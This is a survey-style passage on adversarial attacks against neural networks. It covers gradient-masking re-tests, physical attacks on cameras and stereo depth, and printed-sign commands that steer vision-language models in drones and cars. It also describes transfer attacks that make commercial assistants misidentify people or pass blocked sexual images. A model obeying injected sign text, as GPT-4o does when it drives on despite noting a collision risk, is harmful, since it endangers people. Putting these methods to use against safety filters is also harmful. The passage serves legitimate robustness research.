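Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero or undefined and can't guide an attack. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the model's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient, a method they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity limit of about 8/255. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gave without any encoding. The designers had trained their network on examples from a weak attack, so it learned to resist that attack but remained vulnerable to the stronger one.

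Some defences add randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it, so an attack tuned to one random choice tended to fail on the next. Its designers said an attack covering many more of these choices was "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a random sample of the choices at every step, a method known as Expectation over Transformation, and reduced the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

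PixelDefend and Defense-GAN clean the image before classifying it, which is usually called purification. A generative model replaces the input with a similar picture that is closer to the images it was trained on, and the classifier sees only the replacement. The cleaning takes many steps, and a gradient computed back through all of them tends to shrink towards zero or grow extremely large. Athalye and colleagues again substituted a simpler function when computing the gradient, and PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from a claimed 46% to 9%. They only partly defeated Defense-GAN, with an attack success rate of 45% on MNIST. They also found adversarial examples among the pictures that Defense-GAN's own generator can produce. A perfect cleaner would leave those pictures unchanged, so some of the defence's strength in practice came from imperfect cleaning.

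Both of the defences that did not mask gradients were forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower either one's claims.

They also published five warning signs for people testing their own defences. Masking is likely if one-step attacks beat repeated ones, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. It is also likely if allowing larger changes doesn't clearly raise the success rate, or if an attack allowed unlimited changes ever fails. Thermometer encoding had already shown the second sign in its designers' own results. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack, which was supposed to be stronger, cut it only to 80%.

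### Thirteen defences that came with adaptive tests

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got past all of them. They picked the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate how often defences in general would fail, but they made the selection before they knew the results and reported every case. The designers of all but one defence agreed that the attacks worked.

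Four of the image defences fairly represent the range. All figures are accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes of up to 0.01 for the diverse ensemble and about 8/255 for the rest.

| Defence | How it works | Claimed | Re-tested | What the first test missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Each layer keeps only its strongest signals | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients held good only over minute distances |
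| Error-correcting codes | Many yes-or-no classifiers jointly spell out the label | 57% | under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradients |
| Diverse ensemble | Several networks trained to differ in their wrong answers | 48.4% | 0% | The search stopped too early |
| Mixup inference | Blends the input with other images before classifying | about 57% | 43.9% | The attack averaged finished failures, not gradients |

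The k-winners design masks gradients on purpose. Changing the image by a fraction of a percent can switch on a different set of signals, so the loss is broken into many small pieces, and the slope of one piece doesn't predict the slope of the next. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the overall slope by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around the image. Against that attack, the network did far worse than one with adversarial training alone.

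Existing attacks were enough to defeat the diverse ensemble. Its original evaluation used only ten steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three random starts per image. For the few images still classified correctly, Tramèr and colleagues used an attack that starts from a badly distorted, misclassified image and works back towards the original. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times cut accuracy to zero.

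Mixup inference was overestimated in a different way. It scored 43.9%, but the underlying network scored 42.5% without the defence, so the blending added only 1.4 percentage points.

The Odds are Odd proposed detecting attacks by adding noise to an image and measuring how the logits change, and reported catching 71.4% of adversarial examples. PGD tends to produce images on which the model is unusually confident, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces images unusually close to the boundary between two labels, and the test can detect both traits. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose an ordinary image from another class and searched for an adversarial image with the same logits. After they made the logits match under added noise as well, the detector caught none of the adversarial images, though it still flagged some unaltered images by mistake.

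Almost every technique in these attacks was already in the literature. Tramèr and colleagues argue that designers missed the attacks because they often reused one that had beaten an earlier defence, without asking whether it suited the new one. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences.

### How far a fixed set of attacks gets

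A month later, Croce and Hein (2020) came close to testing that conclusion in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They assembled AutoAttack, a set of four attack procedures that run with the same settings on every model. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four succeeds.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with steps of twice the permitted change and check progress at set intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a loss built to survive the kind of scaling that defeated attacks on distillation:

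DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the loss does not change. The third procedure, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients.

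One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 81.3%. Its accuracy was 79.7% under the cross-entropy version of the attack, which would suggest a nearly perfect defence, but 41.2% under the targeted DLR version with the same number of steps per run.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models that give the same answer every time, taken from recent defence papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than published for 48 of them. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight, and one MNIST model went from 64.25% to zero. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its designers had used a search with 180 restarts that took far more computation. Croce and Hein also tested nine randomised models, and all had lower accuracy than published, seven of them by more than 10 points. The sample leaves out models whose designers did not reply or could not supply a model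 or code.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that aren't adapted to the defence, would have caught most of the large errors, but it doesn't always reveal their full size. A k-winners network kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 0.16% under the attack Tramèr and colleagues designed for it. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

The leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, models whose answers are partly random, and models that run an optimisation loop on each input, because its founders think a standard test is unreliable for them. These correspond closely to the three kinds of obfuscation that Athalye and colleagues had described. RobustBench also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable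 and publishes a lower robustness figure whenever someone finds a better attack. Its exclusions leave out whole families of defence, including many that rely on randomness or purification.

### Masking in newer models

The five warning signs of gradient masking soon became a routine check, and some designers treated passing it as proof that a defence did not rely on masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that defences which inject random noise can pass the check even when their robustness comes from masking. Athalye and colleagues, who proposed the signs, had warned that the list might miss cases.

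Gradient masking also occurs in models with no obvious component that causes it. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a strong form in smooth models, which have no step function or image compression to break the gradient. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting, a repeated gradient attack left a small standard network with 16% accuracy even though it could change every pixel by the full 255 steps. An attacker with that freedom can replace the picture with anything, so accuracy above zero is a warning sign that the attack is failing. The researchers responded by working on the attack.

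The most prominent recent re-test concerns a defence called *Ensemble everything everywhere*, published in August 2024. The defence shrinks the image to several resolutions, adds noise, enlarges the copies again, adds more noise, and gives the whole stack to one network. It also takes predictions from several intermediate layers of that network and merges them with a rule meant to be harder to manipulate than an average. Other researchers published the re-test that November as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. These figures are corrected from an earlier version of the re-test, which contained a bug.

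The same mistakes were still appearing six years after the ICLR study. Several of the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020 had also used noise or merged predictions.

### What survived re-testing

Adversarial training is the main exception to this record. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under twenty rounds of PGD. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% in 2018. In 2020, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the public version of the model from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. The tests differ in detail, but three years of better attacks changed the measured accuracy by only a few points. Croce and Hein found that nearly all the most robust models they tested used variations of adversarial training, and that several newer defences that claimed to beat it were weaker.

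Later models built on it improved the figure without the usual collapse under re-testing. In 2021 the top entry on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at the same limit of 8/255, had a robust accuracy of 66.58% under AutoAttack. A stronger combination of attacks lowered it to 66.56%. The figures for the next two entries changed by 0.01 and 0.06 points. A hidden weakness of the k-winners kind would probably have shown up by now in models this heavily tested. However, researchers develop new attacks on the same few public models, and Croce and colleagues worry that some attacks have become too specialised to them.

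Pixel changes of the size Mądry and colleagues had used in 2017 defeated the k-winners network, and PGD with more steps defeated the ensemble. Both attacks stayed within the space the designers had specified but had searched poorly. A long list of such failures is strong evidence that people overestimate robustness, but not that the number of attack types is unlimited, because none of these attacks adds a type. If anything, the results for adversarially trained models suggest that successive attacks within one fixed ball can converge on a stable estimate of robustness. But a network with much the same training dropped to 6.0% accuracy when Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted its images, which a better search of the ball would not have predicted.

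The most robust MNIST model in Croce and Hein's study had been trained to have provable certificates. At an L-infinity limit of 0.3, it was provably robust on 93.32% of test images, and 93.96% survived AutoAttack, so no future attack within that limit can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 percentage points. No comparable guarantee existed for the leading CIFAR-10 models. Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on that dataset at large limits. For models not trained for certification, the accuracy that can be proved is often far below the accuracy measured under attack.

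## Attacks on cameras, machines and models that read text

Apart from Brown and colleagues' printed patch, the attacks described so far mostly alter an image file just before the model reads it. Someone trying to mislead a car or a drone can rarely do that, but they can change the object in front of the camera, the light falling on it, the lens, or the electronics that turn light into an image. Some machines then calculate distances from the image, and newer ones read any text in it. Researchers have demonstrated attacks at each of these stages, often on equipment that anyone can buy.

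### Objects and the light on them

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. They designed the stickers to work across a range of viewing conditions, because a camera on the road captures a sign from many distances and angles. They also kept the changes to a few small areas so that the result looked like graffiti. The stickers made a road-sign classifier give a wrong label, chosen in advance by the researchers, for every photograph taken in the lab and for 84.8% of video frames recorded from a moving car.

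They tested a classifier, though, and a car has other ways to notice danger. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that if a self-driving car misses a stop sign, it will still detect crossing traffic and brake.

An attacker can also change the light on an object without altering the object itself. In *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong, Liu and colleagues cast shadows of chosen shapes on road signs. Drivers would have no reason to suspect such an attack, because shadows on signs are common. In digital tests, the shadows fooled classifiers on 98.2% of images from an American set of signs and 90.5% from a German one. In outdoor tests with a moving camera, they succeeded more than 95% of the time.

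Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested complete commercial products in *Phantom of the ADAS*. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked for it. The car also stopped for a road sign shown for a fraction of a second in a billboard advert. It treated both flat images as real objects, although neither was a subtle alteration and a person would see only a projection or an advert.

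### Inside the camera

Most inexpensive cameras record an image one row at a time, a design known as a rolling shutter. If a lamp flickers faster than people can see, the camera records some rows while the lamp is bright and others while it is dim, so the image has stripes. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) controlled the flicker of LED lamps so that the stripes made an ImageNet classifier give a label of their choice, with a success rate of up to 84%. A defender inspecting the scene would see only a normally lit object, because the stripes appear only in the camera's image.

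Many cameras also have a stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with motion sensors and corrects for it. Sound at the right frequencies can disturb these sensors. In *Poltergeist* (2021), Ji, Cheng and colleagues used sound to make a stationary camera correct for movement that had not happened, which blurred the image. By choosing the blur, they could make a detector miss objects, report objects that were not there, or mislabel objects. They tested four detectors from academic research and one from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The attacker does not touch the scene or the camera, and the neural network processes the image as it would any other blurred picture.

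An attacker with brief physical access to a camera can mislead it by damaging the lens. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch that changes how far away objects seem to be, and tests it on approaching vehicles by day and by night. The attack also worked on a commercial stereo camera, which has two lenses, when the researchers scratched only one of them. They tried three defences. Software that removes lens flare reduced the error but risked deleting real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Adversarial training failed when the researchers optimised the scratch again for the retrained model. They suggest that a defence probably has to inspect the optics as well as the estimated distances. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) reports a related attack in which researchers in Munich placed tape over a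 car's camera or its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

Adding a sensor can help, but it also gives the attacker another device to target. Some systems use an infrared depth sensor to check whether a photograph shows a real scene or a picture of a screen or print. This check assumes that the camera and the infrared sensor receive the same view. In *Breaking Infrared Recapture Detection*, Ishizue, Rampazzi and Sugawara (2026) used an inexpensive optical filter to send a different view to each. They showed the camera a photograph of a person and the infrared sensor a physical object, in some cases made of cardboard, and got past the best available checks.

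### Two cameras and a false distance

A stereo camera works out distance from how far an object shifts between its two images, which engineers call the disparity. Near objects shift more than far ones. If the lenses are b metres apart and the focal length is f pixels, an object with a disparity of d pixels is at a distance of

Z = f · b / d

To find d, the software takes a small area of the left image and looks along the same row of the right image for the best match. In the notation of *DepthVanish* (2025),

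d*(x) = arg min over d of C(x, d)

where C(x, d) is the matching cost, a measure of how badly position x in the left image agrees with position x − d in the right. Suppose the surface has stripes that repeat every s pixels. Moving the match by one whole stripe pattern makes almost no difference to the cost, so

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for any whole number n

and the software has several equally good answers.

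If a stereo camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and lenses 12 cm apart, f·b is 84, and an object 7 m away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the object's stripes repeat every 4 pixels, disparities of 8 and 16 match about as well, which correspond to distances of 10.5 m and 5.25 m. A small matching error can therefore change the estimated distance to an obstacle by metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that stereo systems report for real obstacles (*Illusion of Depth*, 2026). They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely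 used self-driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

In the driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said the same error can happen without an attacker, for example in front of a striped fence.

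The result doesn't depend on the faults of neural networks, since the two standard algorithms are hand-written and use no training data. Bhupathiraju and colleagues trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated. The networks have a similar weakness because they solve the same matching problem. Someone listing attacks on neural networks could easily leave this one out, even though the ambiguity of repeated patterns follows from a one-line formula.

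Not every repeated pattern works. *DepthVanish* tested a patch made by repeating a pattern, but it barely changed the estimated distance, which was 7.1 m against a true distance of 7 m. The paper therefore optimised the spacing inside the patch. Bhupathiraju and colleagues, however, say their attack needs no sophisticated machine-learning methods. The two teams used different equipment and models, and the size of the pattern relative to the camera's pixels may matter a great deal.

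Stereo cameras had already been attacked in 2021, when Zhou, Yan and colleagues used only light to mislead two commercial cameras from the same product lines, ZED and Intel RealSense. Their attack, *DoubleStar*, uses two light sources to create bright spots in both images. The software matches one source's spot in the left image with the other source's spot in the right. Depending on the arrangement, the camera reports either an object much closer than the lights, which were 9 m away in one test, or a distance so large that a real obstacle blends into the background.

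Other teams have used printed surfaces. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covers a whole object with a camouflage texture. The texture is designed to look consistent to both cameras from many viewpoints and to blend the object into the background. In tests of a full self-driving system, it led to missed obstacles and bad route planning. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), a small ground vehicle drove towards patches and recorded about 144 pairs of images per test. The vehicle had no sensor to measure true distance, so the researchers also estimated it from the images, which makes the size of the errors less certain.

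The attacks in these papers change different things (projected light, a whole surface, a small patch), but all rely on false matches between two images. A defender's list of such patterns would be long and probably incomplete. Rampazzi's team tried to fix the matching instead of training models on more bad patterns. For the hand-written algorithms, they added a step that recognises a repeated pattern and stops the software from choosing the wrong match, and they modified the neural networks to respond differently to such patterns. If this works, it would protect against many patterns that nobody has tried. The paper appeared only in September 2026, so other researchers have had little time to test the defence with adaptive attacks.

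### Written words

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and an image and a phrase that match get similar lists. To classify a picture, a user supplies some possible labels, and CLIP picks the one that fits best. CLIP could learn to read without being deliberately taught, because many images in its training data contain words that also appear in their captions.

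In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues stuck a handwritten label saying "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple. CLIP had recognised the apple without the label, but now gave "iPod" a probability of 99.7%. Researchers call this a typographic attack. It requires only pen and paper, with no optimisation, and anyone can see both the apple and the label.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, can also treat written words in an image as an instruction. Engineers have started to use such models to make decisions for drones and vehicles. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can influence these decisions with a printed sign.

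The attacker in *CHAI* has only black-box access to the model, and can choose any phrase that fits on a sign, in any colour, font, size and position. Burbano and colleagues narrowed the search in two stages. First, a second language model suggested short commands, with feedback on which earlier ones had worked, until the researchers had a small dictionary of phrases. Then an optimiser tried combinations of phrase and colour on a set of images, kept the most successful ones, and focused its next attempts on similar combinations. The researchers wanted a single sign that works on many images, because an attacker can't know exactly what a passing drone's camera will capture.

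Burbano and colleagues tried three tasks. In the first, a drone has to make an emergency landing on one of two roofs, and the sign is on the crowded one. In the second, a drone system called CloudTrack looks for a police car, and the sign is on a civilian car. The third uses DriveLM, a driving system that answers a series of questions about the scene before choosing a manoeuvre. The table gives the share of answers that matched what the attacker wanted, on images they had not used to design the signs. InternVL2.5 is a smaller model with publicly available parameters.

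| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the answer the attacker wanted even with no sign in view, so its results with a sign overstate the attack's effect. In the driving task, the sign made that answer only about 18 percentage points more frequent. With GPT-4o, the sign caused nearly all of the effect.

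Some figures in press reports differ from those in the paper. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* gives a 68.1% success rate for the drone landing, while the paper reports 72.75% for GPT-4o on the images used to design the sign and 71.4% on new ones. The lower number may come from an earlier version of the paper. The reported 81.8% for DriveLM is correct for the images used to design the sign. For CloudTrack, both The Decoder and the paper's introduction give 95.5%, but the paper's results table gives 92.0% for GPT-4o and 92.5% for InternVL2.5.

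Burbano and colleagues also tested printed signs on a small robot car with another car stopped in front of it. GPT-4o's output was to drive on in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other car and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The corresponding figures for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One of GPT-4o's written explanations included a warning that the robot could collide with something if it moved forward, but still recommended moving forward because the sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" suggested that this was safe.

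The choice of words mattered most in the police-car task. GPT-4o never gave the attacker's answer for a poorly chosen phrase in optimised colours, but did so 86.5% of the time for phrases from the dictionary in plain colours. Colours had a larger effect in the landing task, where they raised the success rate from 25.5% to 72.75%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the driving examples, so a bystander might not understand them.

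An image classifier that can't read might recognize a sign saying "Proceed" as a sign, but it can't take the word as an order. Burbano and colleagues make the same point about simpler perception networks. A list of attacks drawn up for those classifiers could not have included commands on signs. By 2025, though, the general idea was not surprising. Goh and colleagues had shown in 2021 that written words could override the rest of a picture, and other papers had already used text in images to mislead vision-language models.

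In a narrow mathematical sense, the sign belongs to a known attack type, since a printed sign is one possible patch. Burbano and colleagues suggest that certified defences against patches might therefore extend to signs. But drivers are supposed to obey some signs, and a defence that guarantees the same answer whatever appears in a small region would also make the car ignore a temporary stop sign held up by a road worker. To distinguish an attack from a legitimate sign, the model has to judge whether the instruction is appropriate in the situation, and a limit on changed pixels can't express that.

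The researchers reject two simpler fixes on similar grounds. Verifying who put up each sign works in a closed setting but not on a public street, and preventing the model from reading would remove one of the reasons for using it. They leave adversarial training for later work. The models they tested are well behind the newest ones, which may follow stray signs less often.

### Old attacks on new models

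Small pixel changes still work on models that answer in sentences. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) used PGD to alter the images given to two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both models then answered questions about the pictures less accurately. Llama's accuracy fell less, especially under larger changes, but was lower to begin with.

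An attacker can run PGD directly on an open model, but the parameters of commercial models are secret. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial models by transfer. They ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models to alter a picture until its internal representations resembled those of a different, chosen picture. They then gave the altered picture to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. They made hundreds of attempts to get models to misidentify a person or let through sexual images that a filter should block, and the success rate ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

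Zhang and colleagues deliberately used no new method. They describe their techniques as more than ten years old, and the transfer method dates from 2016. The attack space, small changes to pixels, is also old. But people now use the answers differently. Someone who sees a classifier call a panda a gibbon can notice the mistake, but someone who asks an assistant whether a news photograph is genuine may well believe the reply. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because the model is following all its rules and describing the picture as it perceives it.

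The researchers illustrate the attack's limits by imagining an attacker who can make the model see any picture. Even that attacker could not get a model with access to current news to name a living billionaire when asked who died today, because no picture makes that the honest answer. An attacker who also controls the question can get around this by showing readers a headline about a billionaire's death, making the model see a photograph of a particular person, and asking only who it is. The model names the person, and readers assume that person is the billionaire in the headline.

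Robots are another new target. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written task and directly outputs movements for a robot. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, placed a ball with a 3 cm radius and a specially designed surface in a two-armed robot's workspace. They tested two such models, Pi0 and RDT, on 13 simulated tasks, such as opening a laptop or picking up bottles, with ten random seeds per task.

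When the table was clear, the ball lowered the average success rate by 32.3 percentage points for RDT and 39.9 for Pi0. When there was clutter and changing light, the robots succeeded about a third of the time without the ball and about 2% of the time with it.

To design the surface, the researchers made a small random change to its texture, ran the task with the change added and then with it subtracted, and moved the texture in the direction that did more harm. This needs only black-box access. They measured harm by combining whether the task failed, how far the arm strayed from its normal path, and how abruptly it changed direction. Classifiers have no equivalent of the last two measures, so this attacker can optimize for more kinds of harm, even though the object is just a patterned ball.

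Yang and colleagues tried five of the tasks on a real robot. Average success fell from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT and from 60.2% to 28.4% for Pi0. The paper's text at one point reports drops in success rate of 81.4% and 82.2%, but in its table those figures are the share of the simulated effect that carried over to the real robot.

They do not report a test with a plain ball, so some of the drop could come from having any unfamiliar object on the table. Their other experiments suggest that the texture caused most of it. A ball of the same size, with a texture designed only to make the arm's movements jerky, lowered RDT's success on the clear table by 8.2 points, about a quarter of the full effect.

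### What real attackers are known to do

Researchers staged all of the demonstrations above. Ismail writes that the sign attack isn't necessarily a danger to existing self-driving cars yet, and many of the other attacks require equipment, time near the target, or many trial runs on the same model.

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, argue that research has drifted away from what attackers actually do. Several of them worked in industry, and they use evidence from deployed systems, including a commercial detector that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a company's site to steal passwords. They examined pages that had evaded the detector and found tricks such as blurring or cropping the company's logo, which require neither a gradient nor any knowledge of the model. If simple tricks work, criminals have no reason to use more complex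 attacks, and companies have little reason to prioritise defences against them.

Zhang and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that adversarial examples have mostly remained "a theoretical curiosity" and that critics have reasonably asked why they matter, since a sticker or an unusual input often achieves the same thing. They think adversarial examples do matter for commercial assistants, because an attacker who wants to deceive a reader needs the picture to look normal. This is a good reason to expect such attacks, but their results come from tests, not observed misuse.

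The evidence of real use is better in content filtering. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, searched about four million images from social media and found more than 4,000 sexual adverts altered to get past automatic filters while staying recognisable to people. The advertisers had added noise, blurred or rotated the pictures, or covered parts of them. These are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, made for commercial gain and probably by trial and error.

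Ad blocking has a similar conflict of interests, since publishers earn money when an advert gets through. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2019) fooled blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. This was again a test by researchers, and it doesn't show that advertisers were using such methods.

In the evidence from phishing and content filters, attackers seem to reuse a modest number of simple tricks, which makes defense look easier because a company can collect the examples it sees and train against them. But rotating a picture or covering part of it falls outside any small Lp ball, as the researchers' more elaborate attacks do. The record also covers only attacks that somebody noticed, made against the filters of that time. If a filter were trained to handle blurred logos, phishers would have a reason to try something else.

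## Software-style testing as a way to find failures

A company that waits for attackers to act learns about each new attack only after it has worked. Software developers have a similar problem with bugs, so they look for them before release by running the program on a collection of inputs, called a test suite, and checking the results. From 2017, researchers adapted this practice to neural networks. They wanted to find failures automatically and hoped to measure how thorough the testing had been.

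Testers of ordinary programs usually measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run at least once during testing. If no test reaches a line, an error in it stays hidden. Code coverage is almost useless for a neural network, because every image goes through the same lines of code and only the numbers differ. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, ran ten randomly chosen inputs through each of 15 networks and got 100% code coverage every time.

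### How DeepXplore searches

A tester who generates new images also needs to know the right answer for each one, and labeling them by hand is slow. Pei and colleagues borrowed a solution called differential testing. The tester gives the same input to several programs built for the same job, and if their answers differ, at least one program is wrong.

DeepXplore starts from an unlabelled image, the seed, that all the models put in the same class c. It picks one model at random, F_j, and tries to make it disagree with the others by increasing

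obj₁(x) = Σ over k ≠ j of F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ · F_j(x)[c]

where F_k(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c. The value rises when the other models remain confident in c and the chosen model becomes less confident. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on changing the chosen model's answer.

A search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same fault. DeepXplore therefore also rewards images that activate neurons which earlier tests left inactive. A neuron is one of the small units that make up a network. It combines the numbers it receives into a single output and passes that on. DeepXplore picks a neuron n that no test has activated yet and adds its output, f_n(x), to the objective:

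obj(x) = obj₁(x) + λ₂ · f_n(x)

DeepXplore then computes the gradient of this sum with respect to the pixel values and moves the image a step in the direction that increases the sum. If the chosen model's prediction now differs from the others', DeepXplore adds the image to the test suite. Otherwise it takes another step. PGD also climbs a gradient, but it needs the correct label and must keep the image within a fixed distance of the original.

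DeepXplore restricts the kind of change it makes to an image, rather than keeping the change within a norm ball, and enforces this by modifying the gradient before each step. The lighting rule brightens or darkens every pixel by the same amount, depending on the sign of the gradient's average over the whole image. Another rule confines the change to one small rectangle, to simulate something covering part of the lens. A third darkens several tiny squares to simulate dirt on the lens.

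Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five tasks: reading MNIST digits, classifying ImageNet photographs, choosing a steering angle from road footage, detecting malicious PDF files, and detecting malicious Android apps. They started from 2,000 seed inputs per task and changed only the lighting in the images. DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each digit network, 1,720 to 1,930 for each driving network, and 1,969 to 1,996 for each ImageNet network. Each disagreement took about a second to find on a laptop. In one example, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the picture was slightly darker.

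The method can't detect a mistake that all the models share, which is a serious gap for adversarial examples because they often transfer from one network to another. It also works poorly when the models are too alike. When Pei and colleagues trained two digit networks on training sets that differed by one image out of 60,000, DeepXplore found no disagreement within 1,000 steps.

### Neuron coverage

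Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage. For a test suite T, a network with neurons N and a threshold t,

NC(T, t) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / |N|

where out(n, x) is the neuron's output on input x, often rescaled so that each layer's outputs run from 0 to 1. (The formula printed in the paper requires a neuron to exceed t on every input, but the text makes clear that one input is enough.)

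Take a network with five neurons and two test images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, image A activates neurons 1 and 4 and image B activates neurons 3 and 4, so together they cover three of the five neurons, or 60%. Coverage is 80% with a threshold of 0 and 40% with 0.75. Neuron 5 outputs zero for both images, so DeepXplore would next try to change an image until neuron 5 activated.

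The measure is based on the idea that each neuron detects its own feature, so activating more neurons tests more of what the network has learned. Pei and colleagues offered some evidence for this. In a digit-recognition network with 268 neurons, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons on average, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits.

They also ran DeepXplore on digits with and without the coverage term. In three trials, the term raised coverage by 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and what they call diversity by 7% to 30%, while the number of disagreements fell by about a tenth. They measured diversity as the average distance between each generated image and its seed. Because the rule only brightened or darkened images, a greater distance may just mean a stronger change in brightness. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that coverage leads to a wider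 variety of failures.

### DeepTest and DeepGauge

DeepTest, which Tian and colleagues published in 2018, removed the need for several models. It tests a driving network by changing a road image in a way that should hardly affect the steering, such as shifting or rotating it slightly, and then comparing the steering angles before and after. Software testers call the expected relationship between the two outputs a metamorphic relation. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), DeepTest's greedy search keeps combining image changes that raise neuron coverage.

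The expected steering angle no longer makes sense if the image changes too much. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests with the public code for DeepXplore and DeepTest. Many of the road scenes were completely white but kept their original steering angle as the correct answer. Nobody could steer from a blank picture, so failures on these images do not count as adversarial examples. DeepXplore's lighting rule specifies the kind of change but doesn't stop it from going too far.

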